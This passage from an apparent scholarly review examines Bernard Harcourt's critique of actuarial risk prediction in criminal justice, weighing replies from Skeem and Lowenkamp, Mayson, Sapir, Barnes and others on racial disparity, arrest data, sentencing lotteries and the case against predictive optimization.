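Skeem and Lowenkamp accept that some uses of the PCRA "might create disparate impact", meaning that a rule burdens one group more heavily without mentioning it. They also say that relying heavily on criminal history at sentencing will increase racial disparities in prison more than relying on other good predictors. They are therefore closer to Harcourt on the practical question than the argument over "proxy" suggests.

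Their averages allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. In a hypothetical prison with 100 black and 100 white inmates, whose scores follow bell curves with the averages and spread of the paired sample, releasing everyone who scores 5 or less would free about 28 black and 41 white inmates. The black share of those remaining would rise from 50 to 55 per cent. With the unpaired figures, about 25 black and 47 white inmates would be freed, and the black share would rise to more than 58 per cent. Nobody uses the PCRA this way, and prisoners differ from people on supervision, but the change is in the direction Harcourt predicted.

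In the first version of the example, however, the number of black inmates falls from 100 to 72. Harcourt measures racial harm by the imbalance among people in prison. A reformer could reasonably reply that 28 black people have been freed, and that a much smaller prison population is still progress even if the ratio is worse. Slobogin (2024), who defends the instruments against charges of inaccuracy and unfairness, expects a well-designed system of preventive justice to reduce prison populations significantly. Harcourt's argument is strongest when another policy would release just as many people with less imbalance. Releasing the same number of people, 69, without regard to risk would free about 34 from each group.

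The comparison also depends on what the instrument replaces. Sentencing guidelines already give great weight to criminal history. In four jurisdictions that Skeem and Lowenkamp cite, black and white offenders' criminal history scores differed by 0.19 to 0.29 of a standard deviation, somewhat less than the gap in PCRA scores. A state that replaced such guidelines with a PCRA-like instrument might see little change in its racial balance, while a state that had given little weight to criminal records could see a large one.

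### Arrests and crimes

The table of arrest rates is reassuring only if arrest is a fair measure of crime. If police watch black people more closely, an instrument can predict arrest equally well for both races and still exaggerate how often black people offend.

Skeem and Lowenkamp therefore concentrate on violent arrests, where police have less discretion than with drugs or public disorder. They point out that about 60 per cent of robbery victims describe their attackers as black, which matches the arrest figures, and that self-reports of serious offending show similar racial differences. They also deny that their result is "bias predicting bias", partly because criminal history predicts violent arrest about equally well for both races. This last reply is weak, because police may watch anyone with a record more closely, black or white, and then records would predict arrest in both groups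 even if they were a poor guide to who commits crime. The 2017 Marquette University Law School post *Race and Risk Assessment* similarly notes that a long record can turn someone into a "usual suspect". Skeem and Lowenkamp have better evidence in earlier studies, which found that comparable instruments also predict self-reported offending.

Later work has weakened the case for using violent arrests to measure violent offending. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, compared the chances of arrest for black and white violent offenders and found that both the size and the direction of the gap depend on the characteristics of the crime. Violent arrest records are therefore skewed, but not always against black people. Zilka and colleagues found a wider gap between black and white scores once they accounted for crimes without an arrest. They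 saw no such effect for Hispanic people, possibly because of limits in the survey data. The size of the distortion seems to vary by crime and by group, so a test of one federal instrument can't establish how much it affects others.

### Harcourt in the debate on algorithmic fairness

The dispute became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, was biased against black defendants. Among defendants in a Florida county whom police did not rearrest within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9 per cent of those who were black and 23.5 per cent of those who were white as high risk. The company that owned COMPAS replied that a high-risk label meant the same chance of rearrest, about 60 per cent, for both races, and Mayson explains that ProPublica and the company were both right.

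Suppose an instrument labels 50 of 100 black defendants and 25 of 100 white defendants high risk. In each group, police rearrest 60 per cent of those labelled high risk and 20 per cent of the others, so the label means the same chance of rearrest for both races. But of the 60 black defendants whom police don't rearrest, 20 were labelled high risk, or 33 per cent. Of the 70 such white defendants, 10 were, or 14 per cent. When rearrest rates differ between groups, an instrument that makes mistakes can't have both labels that mean the same for each group and equal error rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), which uses the same Florida data, concludes more generally that an instrument without predictive bias can still have a disparate impact, depending on how people use it. This parallels Harcourt's argument but is much more precise.

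Some authors in this debate do cite Harcourt. Potts (2020), in a policy brief for the Roosevelt Institute, cites his 2015 essay for the claim that COMPAS relied heavily on factors closely correlated with race. Mayson cites *Against Prediction* for the early history of parole instruments, and the 2015 essay for the fear that prediction will entrench racial disparity and make the idea of black criminality look scientific. Mayson treats 2014 as the turning point in the debate, because of Starr's article and Holder's speech, and describes Harcourt as expanding on the problem in 2015. Harcourt had already made the argument in the 2010 version of his essay, four years before Starr's article and Holder's speech.

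Mayson accepts Harcourt's premise about criminal history but draws a different conclusion. She compares all prediction to a mirror, because it assumes that the future will repeat the past. If the past was racially unequal, any forecast will be too, whether it comes from a formula or a judge's impressions. Removing criminal history from the formula, or adjusting the scores to make them equal by race, only distorts the mirror. In one study that Mayson cites, Berk adjusted data on young offenders to make the forecasts equal by race, and the algorithm then missed 92 per cent of the white juveniles and 98 per cent of the black juveniles whom police later arrested for violence. Mayson argues that many victims of such mistakes would be black, since most violence occurs within racial groups.

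Mayson thinks the remedy depends on why the records differ. If police arrest black people more often for crimes that all races commit at equal rates, as with marijuana, the data are distorted, and courts should correct them or stop using them. If rates of serious crime differ, the forecast is accurate, and the state should offer people at high risk support instead of confinement. Mayson objects that critics who reject algorithms and return to judges' predictions get forecasts that reflect the same inequality less clearly. This objection applies to many of the critics but not to Harcourt, who rejects both kinds of prediction.

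In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, proposes a standard closer to Harcourt's concerns. He finds both constitutional law and the technical definitions of fairness inadequate. He would judge an instrument by its long-term effect on racial stratification, particularly the net burden it places on a racial minority. An instrument that left black communities worse off overall would fail this standard even if it were equally accurate across racial groups, and the harms to jobs, schooling and families that worry Harcourt would count directly. But an instrument that freed enough black prisoners might pass, even if it worsened the racial imbalance inside prisons.

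### From scores to decisions

Harcourt's prediction is about who is in prison, and a score affects that only through the officials who act on it. Judges can ignore a score or follow it only for some defendants. Mayson notes this limit, citing Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, which made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Stevenson showed that how courts use an instrument may affect people more than the algorithm does. A racial gap in scores could therefore shrink or grow once judges make their decisions.

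Skeem and Lowenkamp's main example of success is Virginia, which used risk assessment at sentencing to divert a quarter of its nonviolent offenders from prison without raising the crime rate. This supports the reformers' claim that the instruments can reduce imprisonment safely. But the figure isn't broken down by race, so it can't show whether the diverted offenders were disproportionately white, as Harcourt would expect.

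## Whether prediction should be given up altogether

Harcourt's third objection to actuarial methods is that prediction changes what people believe an offender deserves. This objection would hold even if an instrument were perfectly accurate and did not affect the racial balance of prisons.

### How a forecast becomes a sentence

The older theories of punishment are vague about how much to punish. A judge who wants a burglar to get what he deserves still can't say whether that means two years or four, and one who wants to deter other burglars doesn't know which sentence would do it. A risk score gives a definite figure, and Harcourt argues that courts therefore drift towards basing punishment on prediction. Sapir's *Against Prevention?* quotes his claim that prediction "has begun to colonize our theories of punishment".

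Harcourt's main evidence is how heavily American sentences weigh criminal records, which he treats as a stand-in for future offending. But Sapir points out that a record can count for other reasons. Some retributivists, who think punishment should match guilt, hold that repeat offenders are more to blame because they have defied the law before. The federal sentencing guidelines cite guilt and deterrence as well as the risk of new crimes. So a heavy penalty for a long record doesn't by itself show that prediction has replaced desert as the basis for punishment.

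Youth is a better test because most people blame a 19-year-old less than a 40-year-old for the same crime, yet an instrument such as the PCRA adds points for being young. If a court gave the younger offender more time because of such a score, it could hardly argue that the offender deserved the extra time.

Barnes replies that nobody has to value only what can be measured. A good statistician first decides what matters, then builds a model from what is measurable and remembers what it leaves out. On this view, courts that define justice by the score have used statistics badly, and the method itself is not at fault. That is true, but Harcourt is describing a habit that institutions formed over decades, and advice to be careful seems a weak remedy for it.

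*Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* (Eaglin, 2019) develops the third critique most fully, explicitly expanding on Harcourt's insight. It traces how three ideas changed over half a century of sentencing reform. "Rehabilitation" used to mean helping an offender rejoin society, and now mostly means managing behaviour through surveillance. Concern for racial justice once extended to the unequal conditions behind unequal sentences, but prediction tools encouraged people to see those conditions as natural facts. Danger and risk were once distinct but have merged. A habitual shoplifter, for example, may be very likely to reoffend without being dangerous in the older sense.

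Eaglin concludes that prediction tools take away the language critics need to object to mass imprisonment, and that no technical improvement to the tools can restore that language. It is hard to show that the tools caused this loss, because American politics became far more punitive over the same decades and the language might have changed anyway.

### The exceptions Harcourt allows

Sapir, a senior public defender in Israel, thinks the third critique needs a firmer foundation to explain why the state shouldn't hold people longer if an instrument really can pick out those who will offend again. Sapir rejects incapacitation, locking people up so that they can't commit crimes, as a purpose of punishment. Sapir argues that it makes people suffer for their traits instead of their acts, and that if this were acceptable, the state would have no reason to wait for a crime before testing the whole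 population for dangerousness. Incapacitation also lets the state avoid spending money on jobs, schools and drug treatment.

Harcourt does not argue for giving up prediction altogether. In the book he allows that it is "perhaps acceptable" for child molesters, terrorists and serial killers. When Sapir objected, Harcourt answered that the ratchet argument depends on weighing harms against benefits, and that more is at stake with these crimes. Sapir accepts this answer for the ratchet argument but not for the third critique. Sapir seems right, because if it is unjust to punish someone for a forecast, it is also unjust when that person is a terrorist.

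Harcourt's other exception is for decisions that were about prediction from the start. He says prediction can't distort the idea of punishment there, because the legal standard was only ever about prediction. Sapir replies that parole could easily qualify, since a parole board arguably exists to judge whether a prisoner is safe to release. Harcourt disagrees because he treats parole as part of the punishment, so the scope of his exception depends heavily on what he counts as punishment. Detention before trial is another awkward case. A judge who holds a defendant as dangerous is making a forecast with or without a risk score, so on Harcourt's own distinction the third critique may not apply.

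### Whether Harcourt would bring back the hunch

Defenders of risk instruments often say that critics who reject algorithms hand the decision back to biased and inconsistent people, and they have strong evidence behind them. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a century of results, starting with the parole studies of the 1920s, that support Meehl's thesis that statistical methods predict better than clinical judgment. According to Recht, the thesis holds only when there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and the evaluator judges predictions and decisions only on average. Predicting rearrest within two years fits these conditions well, but deciding whether a sentence is just does not, because a defendant can complain of an unjust sentence even if the court does well on average.

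Harcourt isn't one of these critics. He calls clinical judgment "the hunch rather than the regression", and writes that "we should not return to the clinical". Shalizi finds this refreshing in a critic of statistics, because outsiders can inspect and criticize a formula but not a police officer's or jailer's intuition. Barnes, by contrast, complains that Harcourt trusts human judgment too little.

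Sapir asks why, in that case, the book limits its criticism to actuarial methods. A psychiatrist who calls a prisoner dangerous because he has an antisocial disorder, or because he won't accept responsibility, also relies on how often such people reoffend. Some widely used instruments combine a score with a clinician's assessment, so actuarial and clinical methods can't always be separated. According to Sapir, Harcourt conceded that the same criticisms could apply to clinical prediction, and explained that he had wanted to address the strongest case for prediction, which in the United States is the actuarial one. He also clarified that he objects to any judgment that depends on differences in offending between groups. That is a better definition than the one in the book, because it covers police officers' stereotypes as well as statistical methods.

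The charge is stronger against a partly adopted version of Harcourt's proposal. If a state cites *Against Prediction* to abolish its risk scores but changes nothing else, its judges will still guess who is dangerous, and no one will be able to check their guesses. To avoid that, Harcourt needs a replacement for both the scores and the judges' guesses.

### Searching by lot

Harcourt would replace prediction with random searches and make no forecasts after conviction. He calls this policing and punishing "prediction-blind", and gives it three pages at the end of the book. He later wrote that the tax authorities could pick returns to audit by a lottery of social security numbers, airport security could search everyone or a random percentage, and highway police could use a random map to spread their patrol cars over busy roads.

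In the example of the 100,000 drivers, profiling gives an innocent minority driver a 30 per cent chance of being searched, compared with 5 per cent for an innocent majority driver. Under random selection, both have a 10 per cent chance. The police still search thousands of innocent people, but nobody is more likely to be searched because of what others in the same group have done.

Barnes objects that even with a lottery, someone must still decide which highways to patrol and how often, which crimes are more serious, and how much effort to take away from them. Barnes expects a lottery to shift discretion elsewhere, as happened when Congress tried to restrain judges with the federal sentencing guidelines. Much of the judges' discretion passed to prosecutors, who could largely settle the sentence by choosing the charge. Barnes also argues that random searches are likely to waste effort, and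 that American constitutional law generally requires some suspicion, or the person's consent, before police can search anyone.

The objection about design is correct, but it matters less than Barnes suggests. A person who sets the odds of a lottery does so publicly and in advance, unlike an officer who chooses cars one at a time. The constitutional objection is more serious for highway searches. Harcourt points to sobriety checkpoints and random airport screening, which show that American law allows some random checks, but neither involves searching a car for drugs.

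Barnes prefers a limited experiment that would keep prediction and use a little randomness to correct it. On some days, chosen at random, highway police would profile as usual. On the others, they would flip a weighted coin to decide whether to stop a speeding driver, and would ask the drivers they stopped for permission to search. Because almost every driver speeds and very few refuse a search, even when carrying drugs, the random days would give police an unbiased estimate of how often each group offends, which would stop the ratchet. Barnes also expects the experiment to reveal each group's elasticity of offending, and argues that complete randomization could not, because police tactics would never vary.

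The first benefit is real, but the second is doubtful if the two kinds of day alternate. A courier who can't tell whether today is a profiling day will respond to the average risk of a search, and will carry drugs equally often on both kinds of day. To measure the response, police would have to keep each policy in place long enough for drivers to notice, or use different policies on different roads. Barnes admits that the design may not work outside highway policing, because no offence elsewhere is as common as speeding, which supplies a nearly complete sample.

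### Sentencing by lot

Harcourt took the idea much further in *Randomization in Criminal Justice* (Harcourt, Harel and colleagues, 2009), which prints a shorter version of *Embracing Chance* with four replies. The legislature would set a sentencing range for each class of felony, and after a conviction the judge would draw a sentence from that range at random. Prisons would assign inmates at random within each security level. Prosecutors could choose by lottery whether to concentrate on drugs, corruption or violent crime in a given year.

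Harcourt's argument rests on his claim that every modern theory of punishment involves leaps of faith. In 1978, a National Academy of Sciences panel found that no sound conclusion was possible about how much punishment deters crime. Harcourt sees little progress since, but deterrence is still used to justify long sentences. Principles can also leave questions unsettled. John Stuart Mill held that the law should punish only conduct that harms others, but couldn't decide whether this allowed it to punish a pimp. Harcourt says that when neither evidence nor principle settles a question, whatever we choose reflects taste or ideology, and that a lottery is the only way to avoid imposing it.

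Harcourt sets limits on the use of chance. We know that murder is worse than theft and that punishing the innocent is wrong, so nobody would draw punishments for murder and pickpocketing "from the same urn" or choose by lot whom to accuse. Within those limits, he sees no loss of deterrence, since an offender would face the same chance of punishment and could face the same average sentence. He cites experiments by Tom Baker, Alon Harel and Tamar Kugler in which uncertain penalties may have deterred people better than fixed ones.

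However, if we can reason that murder is worse than theft, we can probably also reason that a planned assault is worse than one in the heat of an argument. Drawing a sentence at random from the range that proportionality allows for assault ignores that difference. Barnes makes the related point that no one can program fairness and compassion into a machine, and notes that the Supreme Court has been hostile to "arbitrary and capricious" punishment.

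Michael O'Hear, a law professor at Marquette University, favors random selection in policing but not in sentencing. He agrees with Harcourt that chance already decides a great deal, including who gets caught and which judge hears the case. He likes random stops because officers rarely have to explain whom they search, and pulling over every twentieth car might do more against discrimination than any list of criteria. But judges hear both sides in public, give reasons, and face appeal, and a lottery would make that process meaningless. If judges claim more certainty than they have, O'Hear would rather they admitted it. Harcourt answers that only the limits of knowledge, not practical advantages, can settle where chance belongs. That doesn't really address O'Hear's point, since the value of a hearing doesn't depend on the judge knowing the one correct sentence.

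Harel, who helped run the deterrence experiments, would keep the lottery but reject Harcourt's sceptical defence of it. Harel argues that claiming we have no better choice than chance means claiming that chance is better than custom or a legislative vote, which requires the kind of moral argument Harcourt says we have exhausted. Harcourt replies that he isn't a sceptic, since he thinks some things can be known, and that chance is the default because every alternative depends on a hidden preference. But a lottery also depends on preferences, because someone has to decide that the sentencing range for assault is 6 to 12 months and that each month in it is equally likely.

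Ken Levy argues that the state must justify every punishment because people have a right not to be punished, which only a strong enough public interest can override. Harcourt had suggested that it makes little sense to ask where a government gets its right to punish, since punishing is what defines a government. Levy objects that this confuses the power to punish with the right to do so. Harcourt accepts the criticism, and says that beliefs about the right to punish grow out of power relations among the professions. That may be how these beliefs arise, but they could still be true.

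Levy's principle also strengthens Alice Ristroph's objection, which Harcourt found the hardest. She asks why courts shouldn't impose the minimum sentence if reason supports only a range, and concludes that when reasons run out, it is "the time to stop punishing". Suppose 100 people are convicted of an assault that carries 6 to 12 months. A fair lottery would give them 9 months each on average, or 900 months in total, while the minimum would give them 600. On Harcourt's own account, nobody has a reason for the extra 300 months, or 25 years, of imprisonment.

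Harcourt answers by confessing that her last sentence cut into him like a knife. He quotes Nietzsche on a society strong enough to let those who harm it go unpunished, and fears that he is "not yet there". As an argument, this concedes the point. His case against prediction doesn't depend on the sentencing lottery, and a rule of imposing the minimum sentence would ignore forecasts just as completely and imprison fewer people.

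### Later proposals to abandon prediction

Computer scientists have arrived at a similar presumption through different reasoning. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticizes systems that meet three conditions: they use machine learning, they predict a future outcome, and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about an individual. A college that admits applicants by the first-year grades a trained model predicts for them meets all three, but one that admits everyone above a certain test score doesn't, because it uses no trained model. The definition includes COMPAS but excludes PredPol, because police use PredPol's predictions to make decisions about places.

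To show what can go wrong, they imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a forecast of each applicant's chance of an accident. The example illustrates several of their seven objections:

- A good forecast may not lead to a good decision. Knowing that it will rain is enough to tell you to carry an umbrella, but knowing that a teenager is a risky driver doesn't tell you whether to refuse a licence or offer more lessons.
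- Developers can't measure what they care about. Accidents are rare, so the state uses speeding violations instead.
- The data come from the wrong people. Nobody under 16 was driving when the state collected them.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict, whatever the method.
- Changing the algorithm can't remove differences in how well it works for different groups.
- A proper right of appeal uses up the savings that made the system attractive.
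- People adapt to the system. Families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores.

Wang and colleagues picked eight important real-world applications from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", and that developers should have to show a tool is harmless before anyone uses it.

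Wang and colleagues' case against predictive optimization closely parallels Harcourt's presumption against actuarial methods, but the two differ in scope and reasoning. Wang and colleagues' definition requires machine learning, so it excludes Harcourt's original example, Burgess's parole table, which a clerk could add up by hand. They also argue that predictive optimization "fails on its own terms", so a developer who answered all seven of their objections could in principle go ahead. Harcourt's third critique would still apply if a court used that developer's system to set sentences.

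One of the paper's co-authors, Narayanan, does use Harcourt by name in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He argues that researchers have concentrated too much on whether algorithms treat groups equally, and asks whether it would be just to jail people before trial because of a forecast if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. He cites Harcourt and the philosopher R. A. Duff for the argument that such detention moves the idea of justice from rehabilitation and restoration towards incapacitation. Narayanan presents this as a debate worth having, without taking a side.

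That use draws on Harcourt's original objection to prediction and not on his later essays on race. It does not fully match his views, because he does not regret the loss of rehabilitation. In the 2009 exchange, he hopes for the end of punishment as "a practice intended to change humans".

Harcourt would probably resist the remedy in *Interventions over Predictions* for the same reason. The paper, by Barabas and colleagues, proposes using statistical methods to find the causes of crime rather than to forecast it, so that courts can choose help that works. This answers the first objection on the list above, but courts would still be trying to reshape offenders, which Harcourt calls social engineering.

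In *Exposed*, Harcourt extended his study of prediction from the courts to ordinary life. He calls the present an "expository society", in which people willingly give up information about themselves by posting, searching and shopping, while companies and governments collect it. Foucault's model of surveillance was a prison that controlled inmates through fear, because they could never tell whether a guard was watching. Harcourt thinks surveillance now works largely through pleasure. Companies use the data to match each person with others who have behaved alike and guess what that person will want next, which is the same reasoning that parole tables use.

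Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit an offence solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover software that helps officials assess a person's involvement in a crime from objective facts already linked to the crime. This distinction resembles Harcourt's between an actuarial search and one prompted by white powder on the seat, though the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced the law. The word "solely" makes the ban much narrower than his proposal, and forecasts about places remain legal under it.
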